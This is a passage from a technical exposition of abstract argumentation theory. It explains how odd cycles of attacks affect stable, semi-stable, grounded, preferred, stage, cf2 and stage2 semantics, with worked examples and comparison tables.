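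All these conditions are only sufficient. Refining a result by Baumann and Ulbricht, Zhang and Liu also show that a finite framework has a stable extension if and only if some admissible set attacks every odd cycle that has at most one mutual attack. A stable extension is itself such a set, because it cannot contain two neighbours in a cycle and therefore attacks at least one of them. Conversely, if an agent accepts such a set and removes everything it attacks, the arguments that remain undecided contain no odd cycles of this kind, so they have a stable extension of their own, which the agent can add. The set {c} is such a set for the ring of three, and {b} is one for Graph 5. Finding one still requires a search through the admissible sets, and Zhang and Liu leave open whether a weaker condition on the graph alone could replace this condition.

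### Finding the cycle responsible

An agent that needs a definite answer may prefer to revise the framework, and to do that it has to know which part prevents a stable extension. In *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2016), Schulz calls an odd cycle responsible if no stable extension can exist until someone changes that cycle, whatever else they change. Adding an attack on one of the cycle's arguments counts as changing the cycle.

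Suppose a→b→c→a and d→e→f→d are two rings and b also attacks d. All six arguments are undecided, but only the first ring causes this. If we delete b's attack on c, then b, c and e are in and a, d and f are out, although we have not changed the second ring.

Schulz's method finds such cycles by following attacks backwards. It starts from a complete labelling with as few undecided arguments as possible. From any undecided argument, it moves to an undecided attacker, then to an undecided attacker of that one, and so on. The path eventually reaches a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another along attacks and have no undecided attacker outside the group. Any odd cycle in this group is responsible. After the cycle is repaired, the method recomputes the labelling and repeats the search if any argument is still undecided.

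The number of repairs varies widely. Suppose every a in the chain a1→b1→a2→b2→…→an attacks itself. Deleting the self-attack of a1 puts a1 in and b1 out, but a2 still attacks itself and needs repair next, so the agent eventually repairs all n self-attackers. In another of Schulz's examples, one deletion is enough to repair a framework with n + 1 odd cycles.

Schulz and Toni (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Undecisiveness in Preferred and Stable Labellings*, give the example of a physician choosing between therapies. One study favours therapy A over B, another favours B over both C and D, and a third favours C over A. A fourth study recommends D but contains evidence against it, so the argument for D attacks itself. There is also evidence that a fifth therapy, E, does not work. Stable semantics gives the physician no conclusions, not even the uncontested one that E does not work.

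Schulz and Toni look for the smallest sets of arguments whose labels the physician would have to change by revising the framework. A, B and C each form such a set on their own. With new evidence against A, for instance, A would be out, B in, and C and D out. D does not form such a set, because changing its label alone would leave the ring unresolved.

Changing A's label leaves B as the only therapy the physician accepts as effective. Changing B's label leaves both A and B in, and changing C's label leaves both B and C in. B must be in under all three repairs because only the argument for B attacks the incoherent study of D. The self-attacker therefore influences the choice of therapy, just as it influences the belief about John in Graph 5. Withdrawing the study of D would remove that influence, but a search for the smallest change gives no reason to withdraw it.

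### Whether a missing extension is an error

When Dung wrote his paper, many researchers in logic programming thought that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a "bug". Dung gave two counterexamples in which the knowledge base is accurate but has no stable extension.

The first comes from the theory of games in which players form coalitions. Suppose there are three players. Any two of them, or all three, can obtain two units of wealth by cooperating, while a player alone gets nothing. An *imputation* lists what each player receives. One imputation *dominates* another if some coalition could secure its members' shares in the first and each member gets more in the first than in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern define a solution as a set of imputations in which none dominates another and every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

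In this game one solution consists of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any other division gives at least two players less than one unit each. Those two could form a coalition and take one unit each, so a member of the solution dominates that division. If we treat imputations as arguments and domination as attack, the solutions are exactly the stable extensions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game has a solution. They wrote that there could be "no concession as regards existence" and that a game without a solution would require a fundamental change in the theory. About twenty years later, Lucas constructed a ten-person game without a solution, and Shubik pointed out that Lucas's games nevertheless model meaningful economic systems. Dung concluded that stable extensions do not capture the intended meaning of every sensible framework.

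His second example is the stable marriage problem. Each man ranks the women and each woman ranks the men, and the task is to pair them so that no man and woman prefer each other to their assigned partners. The arguments are the possible couples, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers the partner they have in the attacking couple. The stable extensions are exactly the solutions to the problem.

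Dung next allows any two people to marry. A man m and a woman w are each other's first choice. Three other people form a love triangle in which p1 likes p2 best, p2 likes p3 best and p3 likes p1 best. The couple p1–p2 attacks p3–p1, because p1 prefers p2. Likewise, p3–p1 attacks p2–p3, and p2–p3 attacks p1–p2. The couple m–w attacks every other couple that includes m or w, so no acceptable couple can break the cycle of attacks among the three, and there is no stable extension. Dung comments that if something is wrong here, it is the world and not the description of it.

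The examples show that a missing extension need not indicate a mistake. Whether they count against stable semantics depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether everyone can be in a stable marriage, having no extension is the correct result. If m and w ask whether they should marry, the triangle is irrelevant, but an agent using stable semantics cannot advise them because there is no extension. Dung's preferred semantics accepts m–w and leaves the triangle undecided.

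Logic programmers often want the first kind of answer. In *answer set programming*, a programmer writes a program whose *stable models*, the counterparts of stable extensions, are the solutions to a problem. A program for placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another has 92 stable models. The same puzzle with three queens on a three-by-three board has no solution, so its program should have no stable model.

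Odd cycles can exclude unwanted solutions. A program consisting only of the rule "p if not p" has no stable model. If p is absent, the rule produces it, and if p is present, the rule no longer applies and nothing supports p. Adding a condition B gives the rule "p if B and not p". *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* (2017) explains that this rule acts as a constraint on the whole program, since every stable model must either make B false or get p from another rule. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes how even cycles generate alternative possible worlds, and treats constraints as a special case of odd cycles.

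Graph 5 combines the two techniques. Let a mean that a meeting takes place on Monday and b that it takes place on Tuesday, where each holds if the other does not. Add the rule "c if not b and not c", which a programmer might write because the hall is closed on Mondays. The only stable extension is {b}, and this time it is plainly the right answer, since the need to defeat c is the reason the agent ought to choose Tuesday.

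The liar's argument and the closed hall have the same graph, so a semantics based only on the graph must treat them alike, whether c is a requirement that the agent has to meet or an argument that somebody should never have made. Caminada and colleagues trace the disagreement between the two fields to this difference in use. Stable semantics suits constraint problems, assuming the description is complete and correct. If it is not, the agent gets no outcome, even though it could have had an imperfect one. Some logic programmers want to avoid this too. In *Semi-equilibrium models for paracoherent answer set programs*, Amendola, Eiter and colleagues add a third truth value for statements that are believed true, so that a program can have a model even when a statement depends on its own negation.

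### Semi-stable semantics

Caminada's 2006 remedy is to minimise undecided arguments without forbidding them. The *range* of a set consists of its members and everything they attack. A *semi-stable extension* is an admissible set whose range is not strictly contained in the range of any other admissible set. Bart Verheij had proposed an equivalent idea ten years earlier.

Every finite framework has a semi-stable extension, because it has finitely many admissible sets and the empty set is always one of them. If a stable extension exists, its range contains every argument, so every semi-stable extension must also have that range and is therefore stable. An agent that switches from stable to semi-stable semantics therefore gets different positions only in frameworks where it previously had none. Computing one semi-stable extension also shows whether a stable extension exists, because one exists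 exactly when the computed extension leaves no argument undecided.

Caminada and colleagues prove that semi-stable semantics satisfies non-interference. When a framework has two unconnected parts, the range of a set is the union of its ranges in the two parts, so the agent can maximise each separately. The self-discrediting note in one patient's file therefore no longer affects the other patient.

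| Framework | Stable extensions | Semi-stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | none | the empty set |
| Graph 2 | none | the empty set |
| Graph 2, four-witness variant | {a, c, s}, {b, x} | {a, c, s}, {b, x} |
| Graph 3 | none | {q} |
| Graph 4 | none | the empty set |
| Graph 5 | {b} | {b} |

The result for Graph 5 is unchanged, because semi-stable semantics agrees with stable semantics wherever a stable extension exists. The agent still believes the recording because of the liar. Suppose we add a second self-attacker, d, whose only other attacker is a. No conflict-free set now attacks both self-attackers, so there is no stable extension. The range of {a} includes d but not c, and the range of {b} includes c but not d. Neither range contains the other, so both sets are semi-stable and the tie returns. The agent's view of whether John spoke depends on which self-attacking arguments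 are present and which side attacks them.

Cycle length also still matters. In Graph 2 the agent cannot accept that John was born in Colchester, but with four witnesses, one of the two extensions includes that claim.

In Graph 1, semi-stable semantics still accepts no arguments. The empty set is the only admissible set there, so maximising the range changes nothing. *Stage semantics*, the other common fallback, also maximises the range but considers all conflict-free sets, whether or not they defend their members.

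## Grounded and preferred semantics: leaving the cycle undecided

Semi-stable semantics lets an agent leave arguments undecided, but as few as possible. *Grounded* and *preferred* semantics, both from Dung's paper, drop the requirement to leave as few as possible. Under grounded semantics an agent accepts only what every complete extension contains, and under preferred semantics it accepts as much as it can defend. Every framework has a grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, so an odd cycle can no longer leave the agent without one. The cycle stays undecided, and the arguments it attacks often do too.

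### The definitions

To find the grounded extension, an agent first accepts all unattacked arguments. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. In the quarrel about the two governments, the first round gives {w} and the second gives {u, w}. A third round adds nothing, so {u, w} is the grounded extension. In the Nixon diamond, both arguments have an attacker, so the first round gives nothing and the grounded extension is empty.

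Dung describes the procedure with a function F, where F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. Enlarging S keeps every argument it already defends defended, so each set in the sequence ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), … contains the one before it. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, the sequence reaches it after finitely many steps. In an infinite framework, the sequence may keep growing forever, but if each argument has finitely many attackers, the grounded extension is the union of the sets in the sequence.

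A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In a finite framework, we can find one by starting from the empty set, which is always admissible, and moving to larger admissible sets until there are none. In an infinite framework this process may never end, but the union of a growing sequence of admissible sets is also admissible, because any conflict would already appear in one of them. Dung uses this result to propose preferred extensions as solutions for coalition games, including games like Lucas's that have no von Neumann-Morgenstern solution.

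Every preferred extension contains the grounded one. In a tie, grounded semantics leaves both sides undecided, while preferred semantics allows an extension for each. If a simple tie replaces the cycle in Graph 4, grounded semantics leaves e undecided but preferred semantics includes it in both extensions, so a sceptical agent accepts e only under preferred semantics. Baroni and Giacomin cite a proof by Schlechta that no semantics with a single extension can handle such cases properly.

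### Why an odd cycle cannot defend its members

In the ring a1→a2→…→an→a1, each argument's only attacker is the one before it. If an admissible set contains a1, it must attack an, the attacker of a1. Only a(n−1) attacks an, so the set contains a(n−1). By the same reasoning, it contains a(n−3), a(n−5) and so on.

If n is odd and greater than 1, these steps reach a2. But a1 attacks a2, so the set is not conflict-free. If n is 1, a1 attacks itself. We could have started the numbering anywhere, so no admissible set contains any member of an odd ring. If n is even, the steps collect every second argument and return to a1. That set and the set of the remaining arguments are both admissible, so the ring has two preferred extensions.

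In a ring of three, the conflict is immediate because each argument attacks its only possible defender. In a ring of five, a1 does not conflict with its defender a4, but a4 needs a2 to defend it, and a1 attacks a2. This proof, like the one about stable extensions, still holds when the ring is part of a larger framework.

*The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* contains a numerical version of this contrast. Each argument gets a value between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus the highest value among its attackers, and unattacked arguments get 1. A value of 1 means in, 0 means out, and anything between means undecided. In the ring a→b→c→a, the equations are b = 1 − a, c = 1 − b and a = 1 − c. These give a = 1 − a, so all three values must be ½. With a fourth argument in the ring, the equations reduce to a = a, so a can have any value from 0 to 1, including both endpoints.

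### What happens to the arguments the cycle attacks

The table includes versions of Graphs 3 and 4 with a four-member cycle, a→b→c→x→a. In the longer Graph 3, x replaces c as the attacker of p, because Ann is now the one who contradicts Robin. In the longer Graph 4, all four members attack d.

| Framework | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | the empty set | the empty set |
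| Graph 2 | the empty set | the empty set |
| Graph 2, four-witness variant | the empty set | {a, c, s}, {b, x} |
| Graph 3 | the empty set | {q} |
| Graph 3, four-member cycle | the empty set | {a, c, p}, {a, c, q}, {b, x, q} |
| Graph 4 | the empty set | the empty set |
| Graph 4, four-member cycle | the empty set | {a, c, e}, {b, x, e} |
| Graph 5 | the empty set | {a}, {b} |

In Graph 1, b is undecided, the result that worried Dung. If b attacked another argument, that argument would be undecided too. Under preferred semantics, this status spreads down a chain of any length until it reaches an argument that can defend itself or that some accepted argument attacks. In Graph 4, it spreads through d to e. *The Equational Approach* observes that common sense expects d to be out and e to be in. If each argument's value is the product of 1 minus the value of each attacker, instead of depending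 only on the highest attacker's value, d gets 1/8 and e gets 7/8. These values are closer to what common sense expects, but both arguments are still undecided.

Preferred semantics removes the oddity that stable semantics produces in Graph 5. The agent may side with Mary or with the recording, whether or not anyone has presented the liar's argument.

In Graph 3, q attacks its only attacker, so {q} is admissible. Its rival p would need b to defend it against c, but no admissible set contains b, so q is in every preferred extension. With four witnesses, an agent can believe Robin and John. This allows p to be accepted again, so q is no longer in every preferred extension.

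### The objection from the number of witnesses

Pollock's theory gives the same verdict for odd and even cycles but reaches it in different ways. "This difference has always bothered me", Pollock wrote in 2001. Similarly, in Graph 2, a sceptical agent that follows preferred semantics declines to believe that John was born in Colchester whether there are three witnesses or four.

Graph 3 makes the objection more serious, because the length of the cycle changes what the sceptical agent believes. An agent that has heard three witnesses believes Lesley, the bystander behind q. If it hears a fourth join the circle, it stops believing her, although it has learned nothing about her. Baroni and Giacomin (2003), in *Solving semantic problems with odd-length cycles in argumentation*, traced such results to odd cycles and proposed a new semantics to avoid them. Baroni, Giacomin and Guida (2005), in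 *SCC-recursiveness*, later argued from symmetry that all cycles should yield the same results.

An additional witness can remove a belief in one framework and add one in another. In Graph 4, a sceptical agent does not accept e when the cycle has three members, but accepts it when the cycle has four, because each pair of witnesses the agent might believe would defeat d.

Grounded semantics leaves every cycle undecided, whatever its length, if no argument outside the cycle attacks it. For the same reason, it cannot accept e even when d's only attackers are two arguments that attack each other. Anyone who wants to accept e in that case and also treat cycles of all lengths alike needs a different semantics.

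### Two repairs that keep the demand for defence

Baroni and Giacomin first looked for a solution that keeps every extension admissible. They divide a framework into *strongly connected components*, the largest groups of arguments in which every argument can be reached from every other by following attacks. Graph 3 has two, {a, b, c} and {p, q}. An agent can work through the components in order, starting with those that no other component attacks. In each component, it first removes the arguments that its earlier choices attack. If this splits the component, it treats the pieces separately.

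Preferred semantics does not let the agent accept a remaining argument if it has an undecided attacker in an earlier component, but the agent can still accept other arguments in the same component. In Graph 3, the undecided argument c attacks p, which leaves q as the only candidate. Under the first repair, *AD1*, the agent accepts nothing in a component if any remaining argument there has such an attacker. Otherwise AD1 works like preferred semantics. In Graph 3, the agent therefore leaves both p and q undecided. With four witnesses, the extensions are the same as before, and no argument belongs to all of them. So q is not sceptically accepted in either version.

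AD1 fails when the tie is in the same component as the cycle. Suppose John says Robin's and Ruth's statements are both false, and Ruth says John's is false. Let f be the argument that John's statement is false because Ruth says so. The attacks are a→b, b→c, c→a, c→f and f→c, and all four arguments form one component. No undecided argument attacks the component from outside, so AD1 gives the same result as preferred semantics, whose only extension is {a, f}. The agent believes Robin and Ruth. If the ring has four members and f and c still attack each other, the preferred extensions are {b, x, f} and {a, c}, which share no arguments, so the result again depends on the number of witnesses.

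The second repair, *AD2*, keeps AD1's rule and adds another. In a component without undecided attackers from outside, an agent may accept an admissible set only if it contains every argument that attacks any of the set's attackers. The set {a, f} fails because c attacks it, and b also attacks c but is not in the set. No other non-empty set qualifies, so the agent accepts nothing. In the four-member version, both extensions pass. The rule would be too strict for a whole framework, where it could exclude an argument just because an already rejected argument also attacks that argument's attacker. Baroni and Giacomin therefore apply it only inside components, after the agent has removed the arguments that its earlier choices defeat.

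AD2 achieves equal treatment here, but with a serious drawback. The set {a, f} attacks both b and c, so it is a stable extension and leaves nothing undecided. AD2 discards it because a similar framework with one more witness would have had two such extensions, and the agent ends up with no opinion at all.

Neither repair changes the results for Graphs 1, 2 and 4. Baroni and Giacomin prove that every extension under AD1 or AD2 is complete, so b in Graph 1 remains undecided. In Graph 4, the status of e still depends on whether the cycle has three members or four. They conclude that treating all cycles equally requires giving up admissibility, and they favour a semantics called cf2, which accepts arguments from inside the cycle.

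### Dilemmas and paradoxes

Bench-Capon thinks preferred semantics is right to distinguish odd cycles from even ones. His first argument compares cycles with chains. In a chain of attacks that begins with an unattacked argument, the odd-numbered arguments are in and the even-numbered ones are out. We can unroll a cycle into a chain by choosing a starting point and going round repeatedly. In a cycle of four, the starting argument is number 1 on the first lap, 5 on the second and 9 on the third, so its number is always odd and its label never changes. In a cycle of five, it is number 1, then 6, then 11, so its label changes on every lap.

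Suppose the last member of the cycle of five attacks an argument outside it. If we leave the cycle after one lap, that argument is sixth in the chain and should be out. If we leave after two laps, it is eleventh and should be in. We have no reason to prefer either number of laps, so Bench-Capon concludes that the outside argument is as unsettled as the cycle. He accepts that a critic can reject the comparison with a chain, because it treats some member of the cycle as the start.

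The comparison also wrongly implies that preferred semantics should leave q in Graph 3 undecided. q comes two places after the cycle, and its number is odd or even depending on how many laps we count, yet preferred semantics accepts it. Bench-Capon writes that an odd cycle "poisons the whole framework" and keeps the preferred extension empty however many arguments we add. This is false, because adding one unrelated argument that nothing attacks makes the extension non-empty.

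His second argument relies on what the speakers say. It begins with the liar's birthplace, about which he would not accept John's word. However, if John and Mary each call the other's statement false, the agent has a dilemma. It can believe John, who says he was born in Colchester, or Mary, who says John was born in Chelmsford.

With three speakers, as in Graph 2, the agent cannot choose in this way, because believing any one of them leads back to rejecting that speaker. The same happens with five speakers. Suppose John contradicts Robin, Robin contradicts Ann, Ann contradicts George, George contradicts Mary, and Mary contradicts John. If John is right, then Robin is wrong, Ann is right, George is wrong and Mary is right, which makes John wrong. John's claim about his birthplace is no more reliable than his claim about Robin, so Bench-Capon would have the agent accept neither.

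Bench-Capon then introduces Lesley, who says that John was not born in Colchester. Her claim and John's attack each other, and the five speakers do not mention her. All five are in doubt, so the agent cannot use John's claim and accepts Lesley's. With four speakers, the agent could choose to believe the men. John would then be credible again, and Lesley's claim would be only one of the options. On this account, Lesley is equally credible in both cases, and the number of speakers matters because it determines whether she has a credible rival.

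This is a direct answer to Baroni and Giacomin, and it explains how the length of a cycle could matter to a person outside it. But it depends on treating "believe the men" as a serious option. Pollock would say that someone who hears four people contradict one another in a circle has no better reason to believe the men than the women, and so should believe neither. If the listener distrusts all four, Lesley has no credible rival in that case either.

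### What the graph leaves out

Both of John's claims rest on his word, and Bench-Capon himself explains that John's statement gives us good reason to doubt whatever he says. We have this reason even if we don't believe John, because anyone who hears a man call all his own statements false can infer that his word is poor evidence.

Let u be this inference. u attacks both the liar's argument a and the birthplace argument b, and nothing attacks it. Once the graph includes u, a and b are out under grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The agent rejects the birthplace because of u, so the example no longer shows that a self-attacking argument should be able to block its target on its own.

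An example without a shared source supports the opposite verdict on Graph 1. Suppose a note on a museum's notice board says that nothing on the board is reliable and that the clock in the hall is wrong. Let a be the argument that relies on the note for both claims, and let b be the argument that it is noon because the clock shows noon. Then a attacks itself and b. But the clock does not depend on the notice board, so a visitor seems to have no reason to stop trusting it. Splitting the note's message into two arguments does not help, because the first attacks itself and the second, the second attacks b, and all three are undecided.

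The note discredits itself, which is a reason to disregard the note but not the clock. So u attacks a but not b, and the agent accepts b. Adding u gives the plausible verdict in both stories, and the graphs now show the difference between them, since u attacks b only in the liar's case.

This follows Bench-Capon's advice to reconsider how we have represented the arguments before adopting a new semantics. It is a good defence of grounded and preferred semantics, but it differs from his. He argued that the self-attacker's target should stay in doubt, whereas this defence keeps the semantics' rules by adding a reason to reject the self-attacker. It also requires someone, or some part of the system that builds the graph, to recognise the defect and supply u.

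Three witnesses are harder to deal with in this way, because none of them discredits himself. Their exact claims also matter. In Bench-Capon's version each calls another's statement false, and if those are their only statements, no assignment of true and false fits all three. In Pollock's version each calls another unreliable, and an unreliable witness can be right by accident. Mary may be the only reliable one of the three, in which case Robin is wrong about her. The agent then lacks evidence about whom to trust but faces no paradox. The agent also has some reason to hesitate over a claim that Mary disputes, since she may be right. Both versions have the same graph, so preferred semantics gives the same result for both.

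Bench-Capon also thinks that if John, Mary and Robin agree on something, for instance that Mary was born in Cheltenham, their agreement should add nothing to our knowledge. An argument that she was not born there can attack theirs in return, so it is accepted in one of the extensions. Argument d in Graph 4 cannot attack its attackers in return. When the three witnesses all call the maintenance log a forgery, the agent therefore suspends its belief that the thermometer is broken, even though it believes none of the witnesses.

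Bench-Capon presents his case as persuasion rather than proof, and he does not deny that other semantics may be better for some purposes. He traces his intuitions to legal argument and warns that the wording of a question can influence the answer. People may respond differently when asked whether an unrelated cycle's parity should affect an argument than when asked whether parity should be irrelevant to how a cycle behaves.

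The legal background suits even cycles better than odd ones. A court can choose between the two coherent positions in an even cycle, but preferred semantics gives it none for a ring of three, and it still has to rule. *The Equational Approach* describes a hypothetical judge who, given such a ring, might rule that one of the arguments is not serious. Such a ruling adds something to the graph, much as u does.

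### What suspending judgement commits the agent to

An agent that leaves an argument undecided has no opinion on whether to accept it, but it may still be able to act. Pollock thinks that an agent should record its ignorance and take it into account when comparing plans. For example, a museum visitor who suspends belief about the clock can still leave early for a train. But the visitor is then allowing for the risk that the clock is wrong, and the only reason to think it is wrong comes from a self-defeating note.

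The suspension may also last indefinitely. The visitor can look at a watch and get a new argument that it is noon, but the argument from the clock remains undecided until an accepted argument attacks the note. In a debate, this helps anyone who wants to obstruct a claim, because an incoherent objection works as well as a coherent one that nobody has answered. Dung set out to formalise the saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best", but in Graph 1 the last word is an argument that no agent can accept. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) describes admissibility as possibly too conservative because it treats attacks from self-defeating arguments the same as ordinary attacks.

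Preferred semantics can also let a self-defeating objection settle a conflict between two other arguments. Suppose a physician has equally good arguments for two rival diagnoses, p and q, which attack each other. Then a study appears that counts against p, but its own data discredit its method, so its argument attacks both itself and p. No admissible set attacks the study's argument, so none can contain p, and {q} becomes the only preferred extension. The physician now accepts q and treats the patient for it, without having learned anything in its favour. Under grounded semantics, AD1 or AD2, both diagnoses stay undecided, and the physician can weigh the risks of treating either one against those of waiting.

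## Stage, cf2 and stage2 semantics: choosing from inside the cycle

Under preferred semantics, an incoherent study can determine which of two diagnoses is accepted, because an extension must attack every argument that attacks its members, and no accepted argument could attack the study. Stage, cf2 and stage2 semantics drop this requirement, but accepted arguments still must not attack one another.

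All three semantics select from the *naive sets*, the conflict-free sets to which nothing can be added without conflict. In the ring of three witnesses, the naive sets are {a}, {b} and {c}, so an agent can accept one witness. In Graph 1, the only naive set is {b}.

Naive sets are too permissive to serve as a semantics by themselves. In the chain a→b→c, where nothing attacks a, the naive sets are {a, c} and {b}. An agent could therefore accept b even though a attacks it. Baroni and Giacomin point out that a sceptical agent would accept nothing in this chain, because no argument belongs to both sets. The three semantics must exclude sets like {b} here without excluding {a} in the ring.

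### Stage semantics

Verheij's *Two Approaches to Dialectical Argumentation* (1996) compared Dung's admissible sets with what he called the stages of an argument. At any stage, the parties have considered only some arguments, and an accepted argument needs a defence only against those. Gaggl's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the cf2 Argumentation Semantics* (2013) describes this as the first approach in which accepted arguments need not answer every attack.

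In the usual modern definition, a *stage extension* is a conflict-free set whose range is not strictly contained in that of any other conflict-free set. Every stage extension is naive, since adding an argument without conflict would enlarge the range.

The definition also preserves Verheij's idea. A conflict-free set attacks everything else in its own range, so it is a stable extension of the framework restricted to that range. An agent that follows stage semantics sets aside no more arguments than it must, and accepts or rejects each of the rest.

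In Graph 2 there are three naive sets:

- {b} has the range {b, c, s} and leaves a undecided.
- {a, s} has the range {a, b, s} and leaves c undecided.
- {c, s} has the range {a, c, s} and leaves b undecided.

None of the three ranges contains another, so all three sets are stage extensions. With four witnesses, the stage extensions are {a, c, s} and {b, x}, which are also the preferred extensions. With either number of witnesses, an agent may accept that John was born in Colchester but need not.

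In Graph 1 the only stage extension is {b}, which Dung thought one could argue for, so the museum visitor can go on trusting the clock. The physician's two diagnoses are also tied again. Accepting either one covers both and leaves only the incoherent study undecided, so {p} and {q} are both stage extensions.

However, stage semantics does not help with Graph 5. Like semi-stable semantics, it agrees with stable semantics whenever a stable extension exists, so the agent must still believe the silent recording. {b} has a larger range than {a} because b refutes the liar.

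In *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics*, Dvořák and Gaggl give a worse example, with the attacks a→b, b→c, c→b and c→c. Argument b is again that John said nothing, because the recording is silent. The liar's argument c presupposes that John spoke, so b and c attack each other. Argument a is that the recorder was unplugged. It attacks b, and nothing attacks it.

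The only sensible position seems to be {a}. Its range is {a, b}, and the range of {b} is {b, c}. Neither contains the other, so {b} is a stage extension too. The agent may therefore believe the recording and leave undecided whether the recorder was unplugged, although nobody has disputed that it was. Stage semantics allows this because it compares ranges only by inclusion, without regard to the fact that a matters and c doesn't.

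### cf2 semantics: one component at a time

cf2 semantics prevents this by fixing the order in which the agent makes its choices. Baroni and Giacomin's method divides the framework into strongly connected components and starts with those that no other component attacks. In the recorder example the components are {a} and {b, c}. The agent accepts a first, which removes b. Only c is left, and it attacks itself, so the only extension is {a}.

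The full definition refers to itself. A set E is a *cf2 extension* of a framework if one of these conditions holds:

- The framework is empty or has a single component, and E is a naive set.
- The framework has several components. For each component, the part of E inside it is a cf2 extension of what remains of the component after we delete every argument that a member of E outside it attacks.

The definition has to be recursive because a deletion can split a component. Suppose an unattacked argument z attacks b in the ring a→b→c→x→a. After the agent accepts z and deletes b, the chain c→x→a remains. If the agent took a naive set of this chain, it could accept x, despite the attack from c. Applying the definition again splits the chain into three components, so the agent accepts c, deletes x and accepts a.

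In Graph 3 the components are {a, b, c} and {p, q}. The ring offers three choices:

- If the agent accepts c, it deletes p, and q is the only argument left. This gives {c, q}.
- If it accepts b, neither p nor q has an accepted attacker outside its component, so it can choose between them. This gives {b, p} and {b, q}.
- If it accepts a, the attacker c is undecided, and the agent again has both choices. This gives {a, p} and {a, q}.

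No argument belongs to all five extensions. The same is true with four witnesses, where the extensions are {a, c, p}, {a, c, q} and {b, x, q}. A sceptical agent therefore suspends judgement about Lesley's claim, q, in both versions. Baroni and Giacomin wanted this result, which an additional witness had changed under preferred semantics.

In Graph 1, the only naive set of the component {a} is the empty set. Since the agent has accepted nothing that attacks b, it accepts b. In Graph 5, the agent chooses between a and b before it considers c, so both {a} and {b} are extensions. The liar no longer influences whether the agent believes Mary or the recording.

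An agent who chooses {a, p} in Graph 3 accepts p even though c attacks p and the agent has not rejected c. Baroni and Giacomin also considered a stricter rule, CF1, under which an undecided attacker from an earlier component still blocks its target. CF1 excludes {a, p} but allows the other four extensions, and a sceptical agent still accepts nothing. In Graph 1, though, CF1 leaves b undecided, as preferred semantics does.

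cf2 therefore departs from Dung in two places. Inside a component, an accepted argument needs no defence. Between components, only accepted arguments can defeat anything. This second principle contradicts Pollock's view that a provisionally defeated argument is still "infectious". Under cf2, if the agent does not accept an objection from an earlier component, the objection has no force.

Within a component, however, a self-attacker can still affect the outcome. Suppose that in the recorder example John also says the recorder was plugged in, and his argument c now attacks a instead of b. The attacks are then a→b, b→c, c→a and c→c, so all three arguments form one component, whose naive sets are {a} and {b}. The agent may again believe the recording, even though the only objection to the claim that the recorder was unplugged comes from John, who says all his own statements are false. If c did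 not attack a, the only extension would be {a}. cf2 thus prevents a self-attacker from blocking an argument outright, but the self-attacker can still join arguments into a cycle and produce two extensions where there would otherwise be one. The variant SCF2, which grew out of experiments on how people judge such arguments, is meant to avoid this.

The example also illustrates a formal result. Under most semantics, some attacks are redundant, so deleting them would never change the extensions, whatever arguments and attacks we added. Gaggl and Woltran (2013), in *The cf2 argumentation semantics revisited*, prove that no attack is redundant under cf2. Deleting any attack, even one from a self-attacking argument, changes the extensions of some larger framework.

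### The ring of six and the stage2 repair

Baroni and Giacomin designed cf2 to treat odd and even cycles alike, and it does so for rings of three, four and five. A ring of six, a→b→c→d→e→f→a, has two stable extensions, {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}. cf2 also allows {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}.

In a ring, each accepted argument in a naive set comes two or three places after the previous one. If it comes two places after, the argument between them is rejected, because the previous accepted argument attacks it. If it comes three places after, the first argument between them is rejected and the second is undecided. A larger gap would leave room for another accepted argument. A ring of six can have three gaps of two places, which leave nothing undecided, or two gaps of three, which leave two arguments undecided. With {a, d}, for instance, the agent rejects b and e and has no opinion about c and f, which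 attack the two arguments it accepts.

These extra sets can make a sceptical agent lose conclusions. Suppose that c and f each attack an argument g, and g attacks h. Each stable extension of the ring contains c or f, so the agent rejects g and accepts h in both cases. Under cf2 it can also choose {a, d}, which contains neither attacker. It then accepts g, so h is no longer in every extension. The framework has no odd cycle, and under preferred semantics h is in every extension.

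Gaggl and Woltran suggested using stage extensions instead of naive sets within each component, and Dvořák and Gaggl developed this into *stage2* semantics. The definition is the same as for cf2, except that E must be a stage extension when the framework has a single component. In the ring of six, {a, d} covers only a, b, d and e, while {a, c, e} covers everything, so stage2 allows only the two stable extensions.

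In an odd ring of more than one argument, every naive set has at least one step of three between consecutive chosen arguments. The stage extensions are therefore the naive sets with exactly one such step, and each leaves one argument undecided. In rings of three, five and seven, every naive set is a stage extension. In a ring of nine, cf2 also allows sets made up of every third argument, but stage2 excludes them.

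Dvořák and Gaggl prove that every stable extension is a stage2 extension and every stage2 extension is a cf2 extension. They also prove that stage2 and stable semantics give the same extensions whenever every preferred extension is stable.

The table compares the three semantics. In Ruth's framework from earlier, she and John contradict each other, so the attacks are a→b→c→a and c↔f.

| Framework | Stage | cf2 | stage2 |
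|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | {b} | {b} | {b} |
| Graph 2 | {b}, {a, s}, {c, s} | {b}, {a, s}, {c, s} | {b}, {a, s}, {c, s} |
| Graph 3 | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} | {a, p}, {a, q}, {b, p}, {b, q}, {c, q} |
| Graph 4 | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} | {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, e} |
| Graph 5 | {b} | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} |
| Unplugged recorder (a→b, b→c, c→b, c→c) | {a}, {b} | {a} | {a} |
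| Ring of six | the two stable extensions | the two stable extensions, and also {a, d}, {b, e}, {c, f} | the two stable extensions |
| Ruth's framework | {a, f} | {a, f}, {b, f}, {c} | {a, f} |

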